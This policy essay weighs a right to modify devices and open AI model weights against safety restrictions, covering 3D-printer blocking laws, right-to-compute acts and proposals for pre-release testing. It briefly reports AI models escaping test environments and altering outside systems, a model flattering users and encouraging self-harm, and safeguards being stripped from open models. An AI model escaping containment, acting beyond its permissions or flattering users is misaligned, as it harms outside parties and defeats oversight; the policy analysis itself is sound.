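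California's AB 2047 was much stricter when it was introduced in February 2026. It would have made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable or get around the blocking software. EFF pointed out that this would in effect have criminalised most third-party firmware for 3D printers. A later draft limited the crime to people who intended to make firearms, and the final law has no such crime (successive drafts in CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026).

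The text the governor approved on September 26, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM International has published standards for blocking technology. ASTM is a private body that writes technical standards for industry. If published standards show that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. A ban on selling printers that do not meet those requirements follows a year later. If ASTM published a suitable standard by July 2027 and the department used its full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

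California's new 3D printer law exempts printers that the entertainment industry uses only for props. It regulates sales, so people can keep the printers they already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

Neither state's sales ban directly forbids an owner to install other firmware, but both could make it harder. California defines blocking technology as something capable of ensuring that a printer will not start any job before it has checked the file. Replacement firmware could leave out the check, so a maker might lock the firmware to meet the standard. An owner who broke the lock could then violate section 1201, because the federal exemption for 3D printers covers only the use of other materials. This is an inference from the texts, and much depends on requirements that neither state has yet written.

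People in the industry disagree about whether blocking can work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes shape-search software, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' measures but expects them to fail because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. EFF's Rory Mir expects the software to block harmless objects, since a pipe can look like a gun barrel and an S-shaped wall hook can look like the part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Checking designs on a remote server would also expose people's private work.

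Amendments to California's bill lowered what the software had to achieve. EFF noted that an earlier draft required it to stop a technically skilled user from evading it, while the amended version required only a substantial reduction in foreseeable attempts. The final law leaves the Department of Justice to set the standard.

### A safety rule that exempts modifiable software

California also passed a child-safety law that was poorly suited to free operating systems. The Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires an operating system's provider to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup. The system must then signal the user's age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this suits Apple's iOS or Microsoft's Windows, which have an identifiable provider and an account system. But a version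 of Linux may come from volunteers and have no central accounts. The original law also seemed to make people who had contributed code to a system responsible for sending the signal.

Legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856. It would apply the duty to complete operating systems and consumer apps, not to components inside them. It would also exclude anyone who distributes a system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado's law takes a similar approach.

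Unlike most of the exceptions above, this one limits a safety rule to protect the freedom to modify. Slater's reason is that a duty should match what each party knows and controls. Volunteers who publish an operating system cannot monitor the people who install it, but a company that runs an account system can. One drawback is that apps may receive no age signal when a child uses an exempt system. The exclusion also depends on the licence, not the distributor's size, so a large company could qualify if it released its product under a qualifying licence.

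### Five tests

No law or campaign group cited here sets out a general standard for judging such exceptions. The following five tests are a synthesis drawn from comparing these cases:

1. **Harm to others.** The restriction protects people other than the owner who chose to modify the device.
2. **Conduct.** It forbids a harmful act or result and leaves other modifications alone.
3. **Narrow class.** It covers only the devices or functions that create the danger.
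4. **Burden of proof.** It states who has to justify the restriction or prove the harm.
5. **No adequate milder measure.** Nothing less restrictive would prevent the harm well enough.

The first test is the most open to dispute. Someone who believes governments or companies should protect people from their own mistakes will reject it and view Google's rule more favourably.

| Restriction | Harm to others | Conduct | Narrow class | Who bears the burden | No milder measure |
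|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on outside medical repair, if the exemption lapses | Yes | No | Yes | Supporters of repair | No |
| Emissions condition on vehicle software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government, for tampering | Yes |
| FCC rule of 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maker | Yes |
| FCC guidance of March 2015 | Yes | No | No | Maker | No |
| EU Article 3(3)(i) | Yes | No | Not yet set | Unclear | Not shown |
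| Digital Markets Act clause | Partly | Yes | Yes | Gatekeeper | Yes |
| GPL network clause | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Android developer verification | Partly | No | No | Not stated | Disputed |
| 3D-printer exclusion of 2015 | Yes | No | No | Owner | No |
| New York and California print blocking | Yes | No | No | Partly stated | Disputed |

The Digital Markets Act clause only partly passes the first test, because a damaged operating system mostly hurts the phone's owner, although criminals can also use a hijacked phone to attack other people. The clause does well on the fifth test because its phrase "strictly necessary" writes that test into the law. Apple could still apply the clause in a way that fails a test the text itself passes.

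The failures on the second test occur because it is easier to check whether someone has modified a device, or has permission to, than whether the modification is dangerous. The FCC's guidance treated outside firmware as a stand-in for illegal transmission, but Linksys showed that a maker could prevent the transmission without banning the firmware. Android verification has a similar weakness because registration identifies an app's author but does not show what the app does. Google can reply that an identity check makes it harder for a banned scammer to return. That is a reason to think the rule will reduce fraud, but the rule still blocks harmless apps whose authors will not register.

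Google's one-day wait is relevant to the fifth test. If a delay and a few warnings can end a scammer's influence over a victim, Google might have relied on them for all unregistered apps instead of requiring developers to register. Its best answer is that the delay protects people partly because few will wait it out, and that scammers would adapt if the delay became routine.

Print blocking is the hardest case on that test. New York already makes it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun, as Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Lieb's report cites Everytown's count that eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers. Those laws punish the harmful act without restricting other printing. Supporters of blocking can answer that police seldom learn of a gun printed at home until someone has used it,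 so criminal law comes too late. That answer succeeds only if blocking stops people who would otherwise have printed a gun. California's law requires evidence that makers can build the technology, but does not require evidence that it will reduce the number of guns.

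## The case for giving holders of model weights the same right

Most supporters of open weights argue that governments should not restrict people's existing freedom to modify them. They seldom claim a right to modify, as repair campaigners claim a right to install. The best-known statement of this view is the July 2026 open letter that Nvidia organised and Microsoft published. Its signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", so they treat modification as part of openness.

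The letter came out of a dispute over Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering limits on such models. On July 24, Meta, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and 22 other companies and groups urged Washington to hold back, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, signed within days. Anthropic did not sign; it opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety testing.

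The signatories want policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Some of them would profit from this. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, so looking at motives does little to show which side is right.

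Mike Masnick, founder of the technology-policy site Techdirt, defends the letter in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He compares open weights with Linux, which became part of the internet's foundations without most people noticing, and expects an open-weight model to do the same for the next generation of software. If American rules hold open models back, he argues, developers will build on Chinese ones. Linux spread because companies could adapt it to servers, phones and routers, so Masnick's comparison depends on modification, though he does not discuss it as a right.

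His argument is a weak foundation for a right, however, because it depends on who gains. The same reasoning would favour restricting modification if it came to help America's rivals more than American companies, whereas a router owner's claim doesn't depend on international competition.

Masnick and the signatories also defend distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called it theft when foreign companies do it to American models. Masnick regards it as a form of learning from observed results. The signatories accept that unlawfully extracting value from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want narrow remedies. A sweeping ban could affect people who modify models for harmless reasons. For example, the Emory team trained Gemma on reports that GPT-4o had labelled, which is distillation in the signatories' sense,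 so such a ban could have stopped a hospital from sorting its own records.

### What the device arguments become

The argument from an owner's control over their computer applies most easily to model weights. A hospital that fine-tunes Gemma runs a calculation on its own machine, using a file it lawfully obtained. A law against fine-tuning would restrict what people do with their own hardware, much as a bootloader lock does, and a government could hardly enforce it against private users without inspecting their computers. The signatories say that companies should be able to adapt models and run them wherever they like, but they do not derive this from owning the computer. That link is an inference, and it is incomplete because owning a computer does not determine what a person may do to someone else's copyrighted work on it.

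Router owners turn to OpenWrt when the maker's updates stop. The equivalent for AI is a developer retiring a hosted model, though downloaded weights keep working. Slater describes the permission that comes with open-source software as durable, in that people who have a copy can keep using it and someone else can maintain it if the original developer changes direction. Weights do go out of date, because training gives a model no knowledge of later events. Further training is the nearest thing to an update, so a right to modify the weights is worth more here than a right only to keep them.

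The environmental argument mostly doesn't apply to models, since deleting one leaves no electronic waste. It still applies to energy, because adapting an existing model uses less than training a new one. The signatories mention that adapting a model saves money, but not that it saves energy.

The fullest comparison with device lock-in comes from Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he recalls farmers who bought their tractors outright but were "owners on paper but renters in practice" because the manufacturer kept control of the software. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026), the choice between owning and renting matters more to him than the choice between open and closed models.

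Krikorian, however, is more worried about losing control of the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He thinks power is moving there from the weights. With different harnesses, developers can turn the same open model into a scam-call operation or a nurse-advice line. A company with its own copy of the weights could still be tied to one supplier because its years of accumulated records work only in that supplier's harness. Krikorian therefore advises developers to choose open harnesses, store a system's memory in portable formats and keep a second model ready. This advice is closer to the FSFE signatories' demand for open standards than to a right to modify weights. If he is right about the harness, people could win that right and still depend on whoever supplies the harness.

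Krikorian also doubts that a developer's power to cut off access protects the public. He argues that it works only on the developer's own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about were never going to be customers. They can pick from two million open models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, many of which run on a laptop. This argument is strong for models already in circulation but weak for a future model that can do something dangerous that none of the two million can.

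Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, because supporters say the user's data then stays on the user's own servers (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). That alone doesn't justify modifying the model, but privacy also matters in fine-tuning, because the Toronto team would have had to upload its patients' scan reports to fine-tune a hosted model. Privacy is a weaker reason to share a modified model, since models can memorise parts of their training data and a hospital that published its modified weights might expose its patients' records.

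The signatories argue that when many people can examine a model, they will find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it, as happened with open-source software. Someone who holds the weights can also correct a fault that the developer will not fix, but only by training the model, testing it and checking what else has changed. In Toronto, the training that reduced false alarms also made the model miss slightly more fractures. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This makes the copies hard to repair as well as control, since a developer who later discovers a serious flaw in the original has no way to fix them.

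### From repairing the machine to repairing the software

A right over hardware does not obviously cover fine-tuning, which alters someone else's work. Robert Gomulkiewicz, a law professor at the University of Washington, offers a possible link between the two in *Considering a Right to Repair Software* (2023).

He first observes that products depend more and more on software, so keeping them usable can require repairing the code. All software has bugs, and in that sense it always needs repair. The main legal obstacles come from intellectual property law. To fix a program, a person has to copy it and make an altered version, which copyright law calls a derivative work, and the copyright holder has the exclusive right to do both. The fix might also infringe a patent, or require source code that the developer keeps as a trade secret. State legislatures can do little about these obstacles because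 federal copyright and patent law may override their laws.

Congress has already made one exception, in section 117(c) of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner or lessee of a computer copy a program when switching the machine on for maintenance or repair. Gomulkiewicz drafts a similar clause that would allow repair of the program itself. It would let the "owner, lessee, or licensee" of a copy alter or copy the program, or have someone else do it, solely to repair it and only for their own use.

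Gomulkiewicz writes about ordinary programs, so applying his clause to weights is an inference. A court would first have to accept that a file of learned numbers is a computer program. If it did, the word "licensee" would help people who download models, because it answers an obvious objection to the comparison.

The objection is that downloading Gemma is not like buying a router. A router's buyer pays for an object that the maker gives up, while a person who downloads weights usually pays nothing, accepts licence terms, and takes a copy while the developer keeps the original. Perzanowski and Schultz's argument rests on the sale of a copy, so it is much weaker here, and whether a downloader has legal title to anything is disputed. But Gomulkiewicz's clause does not require a sale, and neither do the arguments from privacy, lock-in and uncorrected faults, which would apply equally well to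 a leased phone. Supporters can add that the developer chose to release the weights, and that a person who receives a book as a gift can also write in its margins.

The objection has more force against people who publish a modified model. Installing OpenWrt changes one router, while uploading altered weights makes them available to anyone. The right to modify does not by itself include publication, and Gomulkiewicz's clause would not allow it, because the clause limits the altered copy to the holder's own use. LoRA makes the boundary less clear, because a modifier can share the small correction file without the developer's weights, much as a programmer can publish a patch without the program.

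The clause also covers only a narrow kind of repair. Gomulkiewicz defines repair as restoring a program so that it works according to its "original specifications", or to changes that the author has authorised. Training Gemma to list neck fractures doesn't fit that definition, because it doesn't restore anything. If a developer had said how a model should behave and the model fell short, training it to comply might count as repair, but most fine-tuning trains a model for a task its developer never specified. Removing a model's refusals would usually move it further from what the developer intended. In a footnote, Gomulkiewicz says that a right to repair software could include customisation. A right to fine-tune would have to build on that footnote, because the clause itself doesn't cover customisation.

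Gomulkiewicz is not sure that Congress should legislate. Open-source licences already allow repair. Fixing one bug often creates another, and many open-source developers would stop contributing if they could be sued for the damage. He thinks software users care more about three other things: being able to return to an earlier version, to refuse an update, and to receive repairs for a set period. Holders of open weights already have the first two, because the old file stays on their disk until they delete it and the developer cannot replace it remotely. They generally have no right to receive repairs, so a developer can publish a model with a known fault and never issue a better one. This makes holders' freedom to fix the model themselves more important.

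### Chowdhury's right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the AI-testing organisation Humane Intelligence, takes the repair movement in consumer electronics as her model in her talk *Your right to repair AI systems* (2024). She describes farmers who fought to repair their own AI-powered tractors. She proposes that people without technical expertise should be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them, "or even retrain" them for their own purposes.

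Most of this concerns people who cannot get faults fixed in systems already in use. Reporting a problem does not change the weights, and a patch may change only a filter or other software around the model. Retraining does change the weights, but Chowdhury presents it as the furthest step.

Chowdhury's farmers are also in a different position from someone who has downloaded Gemma, because the manufacturer locks the AI in a tractor. A farmer who wanted to retrain it would need the manufacturer to unlock it or hand over the weights. A right to repair AI would therefore impose duties on companies, like the duty in version 3 of the GPL to supply installation information. Supporters of the right to modify can still fairly cite Chowdhury for the principle that people who rely on an AI system should have some power to change it, though she does not say that anyone may alter any model for any purpose.

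### What people do with modified models

Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the money, according to Mozilla figures that Krikorian cites. He also reports that 79% of developers build with them. These figures measure use rather than modification, so a company that runs Gemma exactly as Google released it still counts toward that third.

Counts of derivatives are more relevant. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen family of open-weight models, reported in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. This figure overstates the amount of retraining, because Hugging Face also lists compressed copies as derivatives, which behave much like the original. The count also doesn't distinguish a useful medical tool from an abandoned experiment or a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards.

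The Toronto and Emory projects are better evidence of benefit. In both, fine-tuning made Gemma models much better at their tasks. The results concern the sorting of written reports, not patients' health, but they show why the right to run a model may not be enough. Without the right to modify its model, the Toronto hospital could have kept a private copy permanently and for free, but the model would have raised too many false alarms to be much use.

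Neither hospital had to remove a safeguard to get its result, so the cases support a right to adapt a model to a task but not a right to remove its refusals. A rule that prohibited only removing refusals would not have affected either project.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to protect computing in general. State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks, describes a "right to compute" as a presumption that people are free to use computers for lawful purposes unless the government can justify a restriction. It counts restrictions on open-source AI models among the threats to that right. Pluribus News reports that backers of Montana's right-to-compute bill also worry that requirements for AI developers could stifle open-source models.

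Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first state law of its kind, protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". A restriction that infringes their rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act defines this as an interest of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, and a restriction is allowed only if no milder measure would work. Few of the safety exceptions for devices set such a strict test.

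A weights file almost certainly counts as a computational resource, since the definition includes software, algorithms and machine learning. Fine-tuning less clearly counts as making use of one, because the Act does not mention modification. The Act applies to government measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of a resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. Fine-tuning Gemma should qualify, since Google publishes the weights partly so that people can adapt them. Most developers do not intend users to remove a model's refusals, so a defendant would have to show that this use is common. A phone owner who wants to replace the operating system has the same difficulty, since the maker of a locked phone plainly does not intend it. On this reading, which no court appears to have tested, the Act protects ordinary fine-tuning better than it protects the right to install. The word "owner"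 could still exclude people who hold weights only under a licence.

Montana's Act restrains only state and local government. It leaves intellectual property law as it is, so a developer can still use its licence to forbid modification. It also does not affect federal law, so Section 1201 still applies in Montana, and the Act would be no defence if Congress restricted open weights.

Montana also keeps the power to punish harmful uses. The Act counts some interests as compelling, including fighting fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes. A Montana law against distributing such deepfakes would probably survive, but a law against fine-tuning image models would be much harder to defend because it would also apply to people who never made a deepfake. However, the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or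 write an exception into another law.

A constitutional right would be harder to undo. New Hampshire legislators proposed an amendment saying the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", but the state's House rejected it in January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026). A separate bill similar to Montana's went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

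Gizmodo reports similar bills in Ohio and South Dakota, and one that failed in Idaho. It notes that these laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI, and that they are spreading while some of the world's largest companies race to build data centres. This criticism has little to do with a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own computer, but it still applies to Montana's Act because the definition of computational resources covers infrastructure of every size. The Act does let the government deal with nuisances that data centres cause. Legislators who wanted to protect only the modification of lawfully held software could write a much narrower law, which would have to mention modification explicitly.

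## The case that model weights call for a stricter rule

Anthropic argued for mandatory testing in a statement by Dario Amodei on July 27, 2026. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese ones. The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and he welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them, but he wants each model's risk judged by testing.

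The argument is older than the Chinese models that prompted his statement. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but expected some future models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They did not claim that any existing model was. Harris (2023), a Berkeley scholar who used to work at Meta, proposed much stronger measures in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*: a pause on new open releases until developers met safety requirements, registration of models above a threshold, and liability for developers, deployers and hosting sites. He concluded that nearly all his rules should cover closed models too. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) likewise rejects the idea that open release by itself makes a model lawful or ethical.

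### Five claimed differences from devices

These authors mostly compare open weights with hosted models or ordinary software. The comparisons with phones, cars and printers that follow are inferences.

**Harm to strangers.** A bad operating system mostly harms the person who installs it on their phone, but a weapon made with a model's help could kill many other people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Anyone able to make a biological weapon probably has years of training, a stable career and a lot to lose. A model that could guide an untrained person through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give the ability to people who already have the motive.

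That danger exists with hosted models too. Anthropic's defences include a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which accounts for almost 5% of some models' running costs. A developer can publish such a filter alongside a model's weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever downloads the weights can leave the filter off.

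Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people he fears may never attempt a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, and most disturbed people may be unable to do months of careful work. He replies that this is flimsy protection because the motive only has to arise once.

Reprogrammed engines and routers also harm strangers, and lawmakers have handled them with narrow exceptions, so harm to strangers does not by itself justify treating weights differently. Weights differ in the scale of the possible harm, because a single car or router can do only limited damage.

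A single modification can put a model with weakened safeguards in the hands of many people, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework together. Soon after Meta released Llama 2, for example, someone published "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without its safeguards. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about making a bomb.

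Jailbreaking tools spread in the same way, since most people who jailbreak a phone use a program someone else wrote. But each program works only on certain phones, and the phone maker's next update can often fix the flaw that the program uses. A design file for a 3D-printed gun is a closer comparison. Anyone can copy the file, though each gun still takes a printer, material and time.

Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. Someone who gets a copy of the model therefore avoids nearly all the expense. But Tse and colleagues caution that the largest current models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

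A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not take back in the same way. Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained to produce hate speech, but only after more than 1,500 downloads, and Harris found it still available elsewhere.

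Like released model weights, a published jailbreak or a copy of OpenWrt cannot be withdrawn. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to update ordinary software, but they see a difference in incentives. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes an ability the user had. The owner of a car reprogrammed for extra power has the same reason to refuse a correction, but an inspector can find the car more easily than a copy of a model.

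A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and limit how much each customer generates. It can do none of this when people run the model on their own hardware. But ordinary computers have always been private in this way, and few owners would want the manufacturer to watch what they do. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters of open weights see the lack of company control as a strength.

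However, devices that harm strangers tend to leave evidence. The FCC can trace an interfering transmitter by its signal, and a mechanic can test a car's exhaust. A modified model running in someone's home leaves no such evidence, so the authorities may learn of it only after somebody has acted on its answers. Private use is therefore a strong reason to restrict modification only when the harm would be too great to deal with afterwards.

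Publishing a technology can help both attackers and defenders. To judge who gains more, Seger and colleagues use a set of factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, including whether attackers could have got the knowledge anyway, how many people would work on defences, and how easily a fix can be made and distributed. These factors favour defenders in ordinary software, because attackers find many flaws without help, and a patch usually works and can reach users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will favour attackers more as AI models become more capable, partly because flaws in a model are hard to locate and fixes are often incomplete.

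Biology is Amodei's main example. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise treatment for millions of people. He expects this to take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Companies that make DNA to order could also stop an attack, but the essay cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Amodei supports mandatory screening of such orders, but not as a replacement for safeguards on models.

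The argument is weaker for hacking, where Amodei himself hopes that defenders can keep up. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says OpenAI was running these closed models with some refusals deliberately reduced. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so investigators used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. A restriction on open weights would have hurt the defenders in this case.

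None of the five features is unique to AI. A printed-gun file has most of them, but each print produces only one gun. The case for a stricter rule depends on the features occurring together in a model that could help someone kill thousands or millions of people. No physical limit would keep the damage small, no one could recall the weights or detect the misuse in time, and a defence might take years. The Toronto team's Gemma-3-4B is just as easy to copy and just as hard to recall or monitor, but those features do little harm because the model lacks a dangerous capability.

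### Restricting release and restricting modification

The proposals for stricter treatment mostly concern when a developer may publish weights, rather than what people may do with weights they already hold. Amodei wants tests before release. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess, before they publish, how someone might fine-tune a model for harm, and to consider a staged release or controlled access for researchers. Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers begin further safety checks at lower capability levels than closed developers do, because they cannot add protection after release. Under any of these proposals, the Toronto hospital could still train its copy of Gemma without asking anyone.

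If release is irreversible, the time to prevent harm is before release, because a later ban on fine-tuning won't bring the weights back. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce, since modification, like misuse, is hard to detect when people run models privately. Amodei says that banning Chinese models would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The same objection applies to a ban on modification, which would bind hospitals and companies but which a terrorist would ignore.

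Someone who wants to restrict modification therefore also has to show, through measurement, that modifying a model adds serious danger beyond what the released version already allows. They then have to show that a ban would stop enough dangerous modifications to justify the burden on everyone else.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) offers the best available answer on enforcement. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to ban models that fail a safety review. He responds to the objection that only outlaws would then have them by saying that gun laws face the same complaint and still improve public safety. People generally download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide these services. A ban would push dangerous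 models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would seldom look.

The same reasoning could support a ban on hosting modified models without safeguards. It is less convincing as a case for banning modification at home, because small models run on a laptop and determined people can share files without a large platform. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week. MacCarthy's answer therefore supports a rule against publishing dangerous versions more than a rule against making them.

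A strict release rule can still restrict modification indirectly. Harris's pause would last until developers could show that removing a model's safety features takes nearly as much effort or money as training a similar model from scratch. Developers would have to build in a kind of lock against fine-tuning, as TP-Link did with its routers after the FCC tightened its radio rules. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than training, so Harris's condition could keep many useful models closed.

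Harris's suggested thresholds would also cover modest models. A model would count as higher risk if it had more than 10 billion weights or cost more than $100,000 to train, even if it met no other criterion. The Emory team's Gemma-3-12B has about 12 billion weights. Harris wrote in 2023 and expected a standards body to adjust the numbers, but a release rule of this kind can still limit modification indirectly. Hospitals would be free to modify any weights they lawfully held, but developers might release fewer models worth modifying.

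### Whether the rules would protect closed-model companies

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if governments make open ones harder to release. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source" after it declined to sign the July open letter. Bill Gurley, another investor, attributed its refusal to commercial strategy. But Google and OpenAI depend on the same business model, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, and both signed, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position.

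Amodei concedes that banning Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The terms of his proposal are better evidence of that than his assurance, because the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models and small developers would be exempt. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold the right structure, but warns that a rich laboratory can more easily afford testing than a small open-source team, and that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

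The same test could still give unequal results. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors customers and filters answers, while an open model with the same abilities fails because anyone can remove those protections. Commentators at Brookings, a Washington research institute, object to such rules in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), saying that penalising open weights would privilege closed systems. Supporters can answer that the unequal result reflects a real difference in danger, but this answer is sound only if the tests measure that danger rather than assume it because the weights are open.

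Anthropic has also argued against a restriction on its own products. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off worldwide because it had no practical way to check every user's nationality, and it objected that other companies' models already offered the capability in question. The Next Web notes that defenders of open weights make much the same argument, but also that selling access to a model differs from publishing it permanently. Because of that difference, Anthropic's position is not plainly inconsistent. But if a capability is already widely available, withholding one more model prevents little harm, whether that model is open or closed. The case for restriction is much stronger for the first model that offers a new and dangerous capability.

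Exempting open models would favour their developers instead. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would then avoid review even though nobody could recall the weights after their release.

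Seger and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, but they still thought government oversight was necessary where the stakes were high enough. Harris proposes to limit the resulting concentration of power with publicly funded computing infrastructure and rules that stop large companies from shutting competitors out of hardware and cloud services.

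### Developers in other countries

An American testing law could not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in China. If the law applied only to American developers, people who wanted an untested model could download a foreign one, and the law might mainly weaken American open models.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. He also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would limit the capabilities of models beyond the reach of American law. MacCarthy would require testing for access to the American market, to give Chinese developers a commercial reason to comply.

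The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is some evidence that agreement is possible. In it, Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, endorses the view that releasing weights is irreversible and calls for extra caution. But the framework is voluntary, and Moonshot is not among its authors.

Without an agreement, a release rule mostly gives defenders more time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That may be long enough to fix known software flaws or require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, but Amodei estimates that it is too short to prepare a full defence against a new pathogen.

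## The case for a general right with narrow exceptions

Rules on release leave open what people may do with published weights. Under the third position, people may modify these weights by default, and lawmakers should restrict modification only to prevent dangers they can define. No source cited here argues in full for this position on fine-tuning, so the case for it draws on broader arguments about open software and open release.

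### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater draws a general principle from California's dispute over age signals: "obligations should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control". He objects that many bills are written for a single company that makes a product, distributes it and can govern what customers do with it. Such bills impose duties that a volunteer project, or a developer that has already published its weights, cannot carry out. He still does not want open projects to be exempt from regulation.

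GitHub, the code-hosting company, objects to a proposed amendment to California's AI Transparency Act for this reason. The amendment would require developers to revoke the licences of downstream users who fail to meet certain obligations, although open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI made a related objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They argued that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

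Like Buytaert's rule for Drupal, the principle would make the Toronto hospital responsible for its own changes to Gemma, because only the hospital knows which scan reports it added.

Nobel and colleagues describe how a developer that publishes powerful weights "as is" gives up control over them, and can then argue in court that it did not cause the harm someone else did with them. This problem in liability law also affects Slater's principle, because a company can escape duties that depend on control by giving up that control. Lawmakers can close this gap by asking what each party knew and controlled when it acted. A developer has full control over its weights until it publishes them, so a duty to test before release fits the principle, but a duty to police every later copy does not.

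### What a model cannot know

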